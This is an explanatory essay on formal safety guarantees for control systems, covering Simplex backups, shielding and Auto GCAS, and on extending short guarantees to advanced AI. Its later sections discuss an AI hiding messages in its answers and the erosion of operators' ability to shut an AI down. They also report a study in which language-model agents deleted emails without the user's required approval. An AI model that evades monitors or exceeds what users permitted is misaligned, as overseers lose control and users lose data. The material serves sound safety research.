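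A grid avoids wrapping, because the program never encloses a set in a simpler shape, but it introduces other numerical errors. The program estimates gradients from neighbouring grid points and adds artificial smoothing to keep the calculation stable, and this smoothing blurs sharp edges in V. The rover's grid points were about 0.2 metres apart along the road, so the obstacle's radius spans only five of them.

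With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's solver produced tubes for a four-variable pursuit that were 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than those of an established solver, mainly because the programs treat the edge of the grid differently and add different amounts of smoothing. After Weekly and Bayen aligned these settings, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent. For a three-variable problem, the programs differed by only four cells out of about 11,200.

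Close agreement doesn't show that either tube is large enough, because the programs use the same numerical scheme and can share its errors. The solution approaches the true one as the grid gets finer, but the tube from any given grid may leave out dangerous states. For a sound proof, the engineer needs a bound on the numerical error and has to treat every state where V is below that bound as unsafe.

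### Splitting the problem

Some systems with many variables consist of parts that barely interact. With 100 points per variable, a single grid over ten variables needs 10²⁰ cells, but separate grids for two groups of four and one group of two need only about 200 million in total. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits certain nonlinear systems without losing accuracy, even when the parts share some states or inputs. It handled quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

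If a system doesn't split exactly, the program can treat one part's influence on another as a disturbance. The result is still sound if the disturbance covers every effect the first part could have on the second, but it is more conservative, because real parts don't combine to cause the worst case.

### Learning the value function

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training penalises the network for violating the equation for V at randomly chosen states and times, so it needs no examples of correct values. It starts near the end of the horizon and gradually moves backwards. According to Paudel and Borquez, the memory and training required depend mainly on how complicated V is, not on the number of variables.

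One later version writes the estimate as l(x) + (T − t)·N(x, t), which is exactly right at the end of the horizon whatever the network N learns. Others guide the training with quick solutions of a linear version of the problem or with plans from model predictive control, and one of these also handles an adversarial disturbance. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach still has difficulty with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints. Random sampling is part of the problem, because only a small share of states determine the boundary of the safe set.

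A low training error doesn't prove safety. *ConDR* (2026) points out that standard training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can class unsafe states as safe. *ConDR* instead trains the network towards a subsolution, a function that never exceeds the true V. Any state that a subsolution classes as safe is safe. But a subsolution must satisfy an inequality at every state, and training checks this only at sampled states.

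One way to check a learned function is to ignore how the network learned it and test whether it satisfies the conditions for a barrier, just as a software checker tests an invariant proposed by a language model. But the check has to cover the whole boundary, and if the program divides the boundary into small pieces, the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Akinwande and colleagues note that computing such certificates is often difficult in practice.

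The other way is statistical. *From Global to Local* (2026) applies it to learned reachable sets, and earlier work by Lin and Bansal used scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. In a basic version, an engineer draws random states that the network classes as safe and simulates the system from each one. If none of about 13,800 simulations fails, the engineer can be 99.9999 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the states classed as safe lead to failure in simulation. If any fail, the engineer can raise the minimum value of V that counts as safe and test again.

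Even 0.1 per cent can be a large region. In six dimensions, a cube with 0.1 per cent of the volume is 32 per cent as wide as the whole space in every direction. If the machine often operates in that region, it will fail much more often than once in a thousand runs. The simulations must also include the disturbances that cause failures. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 random patterns of estimation error from each grid point in a version of the rover problem and still missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found.

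### When there is no useful safe set

A search can fail because the tool tried the wrong kind of function, or because no safe set exists. In the running example, the largest safe state is 5 × (1 − W), where W is the largest disturbance. It falls from 4.5 at W = 0.1 to 2.5 at W = 0.5 and 1 at W = 0.8. At W = 0.83, roughly the largest disturbance that any controller can handle, the safe interval still extends to about 0.83 on either side of zero, and beyond that it disappears all at once.

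A safe set can also be too small to be useful. A parked car with its brakes on can stay safe indefinitely in many places, but a proof that covers only parked cars is no use for driving. Allowing for rarer and stronger disturbances makes the guarantee more credible but shrinks the safe set.

Designers sometimes choose the bound from test data. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues verified a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors in its estimated position and heading stay within bounds that cover 99.68 per cent of the errors seen in tests. The proof doesn't cover the other 0.32 per cent. When the bounds were widened to cover 99.7 per cent, the same controller was no longer safe, although it was safe with other settings.

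The harm from a wrong bound depends partly on the controller. Suppose the disturbance in the running example is really 0.12 at every step instead of at most 0.1. The rule u = −x/4.5 makes the interval from −4.5 to 4.5 invariant under the assumed bound, but with the real disturbance the state drifts from zero past 4.5 in about 80 steps, after which even the full input can't bring it back. With u = −0.7x, the state settles at 0.24. The original proof covers both controllers, but only the second keeps the state far enough from the edge to tolerate the mistake. A filter that intervenes only near the edge has the same weakness as the first controller if the normal controller keeps pushing the state outwards.

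Monitoring can reveal a wrong bound during operation. Bansal and colleagues describe a safety framework that compares its disturbance model with new observations and intervenes when those observations cast doubt on the guarantee. In an experiment, a quadrotor using the framework learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, and it retreated when it met a strong unexpected disturbance.

With solvers as fast as the one by Weekly and Bayen, a robot with few state variables can also recompute its safe set whenever the estimated disturbance changes. The new set may exclude the robot's current state. In the running example, the largest safe state falls to 4.0 when the disturbance bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the state is 4.4 at that moment, no controller can guarantee a return to the safe set.

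## How does a verified backup controller shorten the proof?

The rule u = −x/4.5 can keep the running example safe forever, but it does nothing else. Controllers that do a machine's job well are often too complicated to verify. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use such a controller by pairing it with a simple, verified backup. A small program called the decision module lets the unverified controller act, but switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

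*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while the system is running, and demonstrated it on a process used to make semiconductors. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly, as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Some proposals for advanced AI also use it.

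### Predicting one step instead of many

A state is recoverable if the backup is verified to keep the system safe from there. Before the unverified controller acts, the decision module checks that the system will stay safe until the backup's next chance to take over, and that its state will then be recoverable. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once. By induction, a system that starts in a recoverable state is recoverable at every later decision, because either the check or the backup ensures this each time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same induction for learned controllers.

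In the running example, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, the backup u = −x/4.5 makes every state from −4.5 to 4.5 recoverable. The disturbance w is at most 0.1, so the module can allow an input u if

|1.2x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 4.5.

At x = 2.8, every input from −1 to 1 passes. The largest input that passes is 0.8 at x = 3 and −0.4 at x = 4. At x = 4.5, only −1 passes.

This check doesn't depend on how the unverified controller chose its input, so it works even if the controller is a very large neural network or an adversary wrote it. Each prediction starts from a new measurement and covers a single step, over which the uncertainty is only 0.1. The long-term guarantee comes from the backup's invariant set, which engineers have to verify only once.

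The monitor has to track the boundary of the recoverable set rather than the boundary of the harmful states, because recovery is no longer guaranteed beyond 4.5.

### What a slow switch costs

The check above assumes that the module checks each input before the system applies it. Many modules check less often, and switching to the backup can take time. If the module checks every m steps and the switch takes another s steps, the prediction has to cover m + s steps, during which the unverified controller may apply any input.

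In the running example, the worst input and disturbance together add 1.1 per step, so after d steps a state x can grow to 1.2ᵈx + 5.5 × (1.2ᵈ − 1). This must not exceed 4.5, so x can be at most 10/1.2ᵈ − 5.5. The table compares this limit with the limit for a system guaranteed to apply zero input until the backup takes over.

| Steps before the backup can take over | Highest permitted state, any input | Highest permitted state, input of zero |
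|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| 4 | none | 1.91 |
| 10 | none | 0.31 |

With a delay of four steps, the module can never let the unverified controller act, even at x = 0. Cutting off the unverified controller quickly therefore helps, even if the backup takes longer to start.

### Checking the backup while the machine runs

Computing the recoverable set in advance is often the hardest part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid it by checking a complete backup plan at every step. Neither controller has to be verified. The procedure is:

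1. The advanced controller proposes an input.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of inputs that starts with this one and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks that the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays safe if it follows the sequence and then repeats the last input forever.
4. If the check succeeds, the module stores the new sequence. Otherwise, it keeps the rest of the old one.
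5. The system applies the first input of the stored sequence.

If the system starts with a permanently safe sequence, it always has one, even if both controllers produce nonsense or a check doesn't finish in time. This argument depends entirely on the check in step 3. It resembles the recursive feasibility argument in model predictive control, where the controller can always fall back on the rest of its previous plan.

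That check can accept unsafe sequences in one of the paper's two case studies, where robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Each sequence ends with zero acceleration, so the robots then coast in straight lines. The module accepts the sequence if no two robots' future paths cross, but robots can get too close without crossing paths. Suppose one robot moves at speed 1.5 and another moves in the same direction at 0.5, starting five units ahead and half a unit to the side. Their paths never cross, but after five time units the faster robot passes the other at a distance of 0.5. This flaw did not cause a violation in a test with 12 robots. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units.

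The other case study uses simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. Here the module requires the distance between every pair to be growing at the end of the sequence. This is a better test, because two objects moving in straight lines at constant speed keep separating once they start to. The backup is a set of neural networks designed to avoid collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks were used directly. Black-box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. The check simulates a single exact trajectory, so this half-foot margin would give little protection in real wind.

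Allowing for disturbances is hard if the backup plan is a fixed list of inputs. Mehmood and colleagues computed zonotopes for seven robots whose positions and velocities could each change unpredictably by up to 0.02 per step. Computing 12 steps took only about 2 milliseconds, but by the 12th step each position coordinate could be off by about 0.64. After 50 steps of coasting, it could be off by more than 8, so the robots can't coast safely forever in a crowded area. In the running example, no fixed list of inputs is certain to keep x within ±10 for more than 16 steps.

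The check also has limited time, because the module makes a decision every two seconds. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor handling all 15 aircraft could simulate only about seven seconds of flight per decision. A 90-degree turn at the networks' strongest setting takes 30 seconds, so a real system would have to simulate the aircraft in parallel or keep falling back on old plans.

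### Shielding a learned controller

Model predictive shielding uses a backup policy that reacts to the state instead of a stored list of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) calls a state recoverable if the backup safely brings the system into a known invariant set within N steps. Before each step, the program predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to. It allows the action if that state is recoverable and otherwise uses the backup.

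The lookahead can greatly enlarge a small invariant set. Suppose designers have verified the backup u = −0.7x only for states up to 1.43. Further out, the backup applies the full input of −1. Under the worst disturbance, this brings x down to 1.43 from states up to 3.27 within 5 steps, up to 4.00 within 10 steps and up to 4.42 within 20 steps. The program must now predict N steps of a simple known policy rather than the learned one.

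For a robot that can brake, the invariant set can be the states in which it is standing still. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses this example and extends the method to random disturbances.

If the model of the system is also learned, the check usually becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) predicts the backup's path with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It uses 99.99 per cent confidence sets in an example with a pole balanced on a cart. As with Paudel and Borquez's filter, the risks can add up, so a 0.01 per cent risk per check would leave no guarantee after 10,000 checks. The induction therefore covers unlimited time only if each check is certain.

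### How much performance is lost?

Backup takeovers are easy to count, but the count can be a misleading measure of lost performance. Suppose the advanced controller in the running example always applies +1 to make x as high as possible. No disturbances occur, though the module still has to allow for them. The table compares two backups against a filter that applies the allowed input closest to +1.

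| Safety mechanism | Steps with an intervention, in the long run | Average x |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to u = −x/4.5 | about 95% | 3.5 |
| Switch to u = −0.7x, limited to ±1 | about 85% | 3.5 |
| Apply the closest allowed input | 100% | 4.4 |

The filter intervenes most often but reduces performance the least, because each correction is as small as possible, whereas both backups push x well below the limit before the advanced controller can act again. In Paudel and Borquez's test with a car and a beacon, the filter with a fixed margin intervened far more often than theirs, but there were no collisions with either filter, so the extra interventions did not measurably improve safety.

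Nath and colleagues replace every plan that a learned planner produces with a verified one. They build a library of plans from the same planner, verify each one together with a small tracking controller, and at run time follow the stored plan most similar to the new one. In their tests on a simulated planar quadrotor, executing a diffusion planner's plans directly was safe in 78.5 per cent of 126 cases. Adding the tracking controller raised this to 94.4 per cent, and the verified plans were safe from every state in the starting set.

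The drawback is that the quadrotor may not fly the route the planner wanted. If each sampled plan has a 5 per cent chance of being close enough to the desired one, the theorem requires about 60 samples for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is. Verifying each plan took about two minutes for the planar quadrotor, so verifying 60 would take around two hours. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it would take about 36 hours. The theorem also assumes no disturbances.

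An unverified safety mechanism can be much less safe than it looks. The same paper tested a learned control barrier function meant to override dangerous inputs to a simple vehicle, and only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

### Preventing fighter aircraft from hitting the ground

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind in F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a tight turn. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

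In an automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this fixed manoeuvre as an example of a Simplex backup.

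A rough calculation shows that the system needs to predict only seconds ahead, however long the flight is. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees and pulls up at about 5g. Gravity offsets about 1g of the pull, and the remaining 4g bends the path into an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres. The aircraft loses roughly 210 metres of height before it levels out, plus another 125 metres for each second of delay, including the time needed to roll upright.

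The Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If real emergencies resembled the tests, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.18 per cent. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the system would recover from every possible dive.

Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in service, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same numbers as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the official forecast,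 made before the system entered service, was 14 aircraft and 10 people saved over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of pilots saved already exceeds that forecast.

### When the backup can't help

The backup and the monitor often share equipment with the rest of the machine. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, so it cannot react to an obstacle missing from the database. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against assuming that it would have saved the pilot. He told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that Auto GCAS depends on data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. Software can also fail, for example by entering an endless loop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit for each calculation and separate hardware for the unverified controllers.

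Measurement errors can invalidate a backup verified for exact measurements. Suppose the sensor in the running example is accurate only to within 0.3. When x is 4.5, the sensor may show 4.2, and the backup u = −x/4.5 then applies only −0.93 instead of −1. The worst disturbance takes x to 4.57, from which no controller can guarantee recovery. A slightly stronger backup, which divides the measured value by 4.2 instead of 4.5, keeps the same interval safe. The module's one-step check also needs an extra margin of 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36.

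An emergency can also change the system itself. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the backup was designed for the undamaged system. If damage in the running example reduces the largest available input from 1 to 0.8, the highest recoverable state falls from 4.5 to 3.5. A module that doesn't account for the damage may still let the state reach 4, where the backup can no longer guarantee safety. Designers can verify the backup for the damaged system in advance, but then the advanced controller has to keep the state within ±3.5 even when nothing is broken.

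### Machines that cannot safely stop

Stopping is a convenient fallback because a machine at rest often stays safe without further control. A car can pull over and brake, but stopping in a fast lane or a tunnel may be dangerous. The backup must therefore bring the car to a suitable stopping place, and the car is recoverable only while it can still reach one.

An aircraft has to keep moving, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a human intervenes. Their F-16 test uses such circles as its initial permanently safe plan. But real aircraft run out of fuel, so a sound model has to include the remaining fuel, and the backup has to end with a landing. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and is 6 kilometres from the nearest landing site needs at least ten minutes of battery power to be recoverable. Because hovering drains the battery,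 the drone can become unrecoverable even if it stays in the same place.

Other machines are safe only for a while after they stop. An insulin pump that stops delivering insulin does no immediate harm, but the patient's glucose rises over several hours. A nuclear reactor needs cooling long after shutdown. If the fallback depends on a person taking over, the proof covers only the time until the fuel, the battery or the patient's reserves run out, and it has to assume that someone will take over before then.

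## Can short guarantees prevent harms that take years to appear?

A verified backup lets engineers replace one long proof with many short ones, as long as the machine can always get back to safety. Some researchers want to apply the same idea to advanced AI. The harms they worry about may build up over years, and the system to be kept safe may be a power grid or a whole society instead of a single aircraft.

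### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions could affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the AI or its output meets the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

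If an AI proposes a plan for running a power grid, the verifier can check the plan instead of the neural network that produced it, so nobody has to understand how the AI works. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation is possible or an upper limit on the probability of one.

Operators could let the AI act for a limited period, such as a day, and require a new verification before the next period. If the verification fails, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues expect shorter periods to make verification easier.

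An AI that acts for one day can start something that causes harm ten years later. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, however late they appear. A shorter deployment reduces how long the AI can act, but not necessarily how long its actions have effects.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, defends short guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier only has to prove that the system will stay recoverable until the next check, as in the black-box Simplex architecture, not that the advanced AI will always be safe. Ammann concludes that the approach would lose little of its usefulness even if trustworthy guarantees are feasible only over short horizons.

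Ammann also says the approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do either, unless their behaviour averages out.

Electricity demand shows that averaging out depends on independence. Suppose each of a million households has a 10 per cent chance of using 10 kilowatts and otherwise uses nothing. If they act independently, total demand is almost always within 15 megawatts of 1,000 megawatts. A worst-case bound has to allow for 10,000 megawatts, because all the households could switch on at once. The narrow range no longer holds if a cold evening makes half of them turn on the heating, or if the AI sends them all the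 same price signal. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations of this kind.

### What the critics doubt

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs would not cause its software to fail, but the proof didn't cover faulty transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since about half of these missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

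Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of activity in an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Ammann replies that a safety proof needs a bound, not an exact prediction. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations often rule out harmless cases.

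This example shows that a bound can take far less work than a simulation, but also that a specification can easily miss delayed harm. A virus that can't enter human cells today might mutate. Dickson also mentions that people could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. A check on how the original virus enters cells covers neither possibility.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects more broadly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats directly. The talk also argues that even a small language model has far too many parameters for current verification tools. That argument is weaker against designs that verify only the AI's output.

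People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the proof cover all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a set large enough to be sound may make the bound vacuous. If the model lets the operator of a chemical plant do anything physically possible, it includes an operator who blows up the plant, and the proof fails whatever the AI does. Excluding sabotage makes the proof depend on an assumption about the operator. A proof covering a whole society over ten years would need a great many such assumptions, and nobody has shown how to justify them.

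Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if an AI can be powerful enough to endanger humanity, it must also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, which it can correct along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong.

They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then criticise the assumptions and monitor whether they still hold, but stating them doesn't make them true.

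### When do short guarantees add up?

Suppose that every day a verifier renews an AI's permission to act. Each proof has to show that nothing harmful will happen before the next check, and that the system will then be in a state from which it can continue safely. As with Simplex, safety carries over from each day to the next.

Without the second part, the chain can break, as it did for the planner that followed safe three-step plans until no safe plan remained. In the running example, the second part requires x to stay in the control invariant set, between −4.5 and 4.5.

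The model must also include every slow variable that affects whether the system can continue safely. Leaving out a quantity that changes by 0.1 per cent per day hardly affects a prediction for tomorrow. But if a rule permits a daily rise of 0.1 per cent, the AI can pass every daily check while the quantity grows about 38-fold over ten years (1.001³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 38).

A fixed limit solves this particular problem. If the quantity is not allowed to exceed twice its original value, the check fails on day 694, after about 23 months. But the designers have to know which quantity to limit, and the limit has to leave enough time to recover.

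Small probabilities also add up. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 31 per cent.

The ten-year risk depends heavily on how the daily failures are related. It stays at 1 in 10,000 if a single hidden flaw causes failure either every day or never. It reaches its maximum of 36.5 per cent if a failure on one day rules out failures on all other days.

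Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, they calculate that a verified policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which lowers the guarantee from 69.4 to 63.5 per cent with the figures above.

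### Harm that is already on its way

Some harms become visible only after it is too late to prevent them. Suppose an AI runs a factory that leaks a kilogram of a toxic chemical into the ground every day, and the chemical takes five years to reach a town's well. Each day for about five years, a verifier correctly proves that the well water will be safe for the next day. When the first kilogram arrives, about 1.8 tonnes are still in the ground, so shutting down the factory no longer protects the well.

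Daily checks could prevent a chemical leak from contaminating a well years later if the state included the chemical in the ground. The daily proof would then fail as soon as the leak exceeded what engineers could clean up in time. But somebody has to know about the leak, and how the chemical spreads, before it reaches the well.

Short guarantees are much harder to use against delayed harms that no one has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI to design geoengineering measures and verify that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Those measures would have to work for decades, so verifying them again every day wouldn't avoid the need for a long prediction. Weather is also chaotic, although long-term climate averages may be easier to bound than the weather on a particular day.

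Runtime monitoring, which Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend, detects observations that contradict the world model. In the factory example, measurements of the well water agree with the incomplete model for five years. To detect the leak sooner, a monitor would need sensors in the ground, which the designers would install only if they already suspected a leak.

### When shutting down becomes dangerous

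If a verification fails, the operators need a safe way to stop the AI. Some critical systems, like an aircraft in flight, can't simply be shut down, and Dalrymple and colleagues say these need a trustworthy backup.

The backup can get weaker even while the AI is working well. When an AI first takes over a power grid, experienced engineers can still run the grid by hand. Ten years later, many of them may have retired, and the grid may have become too complicated for anyone to run without the AI. The grid could then be harder to recover than before, even with all its equipment in perfect condition.

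The running example shows how this can invalidate a proof. Suppose each step is a day, and the available input, which represents people's ability to intervene, starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per cent per day. The largest disturbance stays at 0.1. The table shows the highest state that a controller could keep safe forever if the decline stopped at that point.

| Time | Available input | Highest recoverable state |
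|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | none |

The input weakens over time, and after about 6.3 years it cannot counter the worst disturbance even when the state is at zero. Until then, a daily check that treats the current input as permanent will still class some states as recoverable. If the model includes the decline, the proof fails on the first day, because no state can be kept safe forever.

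Operators can slow or stop the decline by regularly running the system without the AI. These drills would also measure how much control people still have. But they cost money and become riskier as the system depends more on the AI. If operators postpone them because stopping the AI seems too dangerous, the system may already have become unrecoverable.

### Language-model agents that run for a long time

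Hatfield-Dodds argues in the same talk that the difference between an AI tool and an agent can be a simple loop, in which a program repeatedly prompts the tool for the next action and carries it out. A guarantee for a single answer doesn't cover what the loop does over a thousand answers.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies one way these agents fail. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After a long conversation about other things, the user asks it to continue the cleanup, and it deletes emails without approval.

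They tested agents on 103 scenarios, five times each. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the safety rule.

| | Rule repeated in the current request | Rule stated only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

In 11.5 per cent of the matched pairs of runs, the agent completed the task safely when the request repeated the rule but unsafely when it did not. The rate was 6.8 to 9.1 per cent for four other models that the researchers accessed online, and 27.8 per cent for a small model they ran themselves. Nobody was attacking or trying to mislead the agents.

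Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens if the agent keeps running. Suppose that at the kth opportunity to break a rule, the chance of a violation is at least εₖ, whatever has happened so far without one. The chance of no violation in n opportunities is then at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)).

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, this chance approaches zero, so a violation is certain eventually. The opportunities don't have to be independent. If every εₖ is at least some fixed ε > 0, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

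A risk that is always above zero doesn't by itself make harm eventually certain. If the chance of harm starts at 1 per cent and halves at each opportunity, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. Even when harm is eventually certain, it can take a very long time. If the chance at the kth opportunity is 1 per cent divided by k, the sum of the chances grows without limit, but the total risk is still only about 13 per cent after a million opportunities.

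The theorem doesn't show that GPT-5.5 or any other model is certain to break a rule. It assumes a minimum risk at each opportunity, whereas the experiment measured an average over selected scenarios. Some tasks may have almost no risk and others a very high one, so putting 11.5 per cent into the formula doesn't justify concluding that an agent has a 70 per cent chance of breaking a rule within ten opportunities.

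A safety proof requires an upper limit on the risk at each opportunity. Shen and colleagues' defence, STAR-Guard, illustrates how hard this limit is to get from tests. STAR-Guard uses a language model to extract safety rules, store them and add the relevant ones to later requests. A fixed program then checks each proposed action against these rules before the agent can carry it out.

With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no failures of this kind in 515 pairs of runs. Even if all the pairs were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. If repeated runs of the same scenario add no information, the upper limit is about 3 per cent. A rate of 0.6 per cent per opportunity would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure within 500 independent opportunities. The fixed program gives a guarantee for each action only if the language model has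 extracted and restored the rule correctly, because the program cannot check an action against a rule the model missed.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Monitoring agents as they run was the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

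In one of the reviewed studies, 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Errors can also arise before any checking begins. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An agent working from a wrong translation can pass the same wrong check every day, so repeating the check doesn't help. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so these figures may change a lot with further research.

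### Budgets, irreversible actions and contracts

One way to limit accumulating risk is to set a limit for the whole period and divide it among the shorter periods within it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of different sizes. Keeping the ten-year risk at or below 1 per cent would require a daily risk of at most about 1 in 363,000.

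Testing alone can hardly establish such a low risk. One system would have to run for about 3,000 years without a failure to give 95 per cent confidence that it meets the daily limit. A thousand identical systems could provide the same evidence in three years, but only if their failures are independent and conditions don't change. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' case for using models as well as tests. The chance that the model is wrong must then also fit within the risk budget.

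A constant limit on daily risk still lets the total risk grow. A limit that allows a 1 per cent risk over ten years allows about 10 per cent over a century. To keep the total low indefinitely, the daily limit has to shrink fast enough that the sum of all the limits stays small, so the evidence for safety has to keep getting stronger.

Budgets can also cover other things that accumulate. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann proposes proving that each answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and refusing, which conveys at most one bit. Over ten years of daily answers, that can still add up to 3,650 bits, enough for about 450 characters of text. Designers who worry about hidden messages therefore also need a budget for the total number of bits.

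Limits on irreversible actions protect the ability to recover. For example, a rule could require human approval before an agent deletes data or releases an organism into the wild. Designers can't ban every irreversible action, because even spending money or burning fuel can't be completely undone. If they permit small losses, they again have to track the total loss, because an agent that may delete 0.1 per cent of the remaining records each day can delete 97 per cent of the original records in ten years.

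Contracts can connect the segments of a long plan. A contract specifies what a segment may assume at its start and what it must guarantee at its end, and each segment's guarantee has to imply the next segment's assumption. Suppose one segment of the running example guarantees that x ends between −4.5 and 4.5, but the next assumes that x starts between −4 and 4. Both proofs can be correct, and the plan can still fail if the first segment ends at x = 4.3. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incompatible assumptions between verified parts as a recurring problem. Dalrymple and colleagues describe research on finding contracts automatically, both for parts of a system and for stretches of time.

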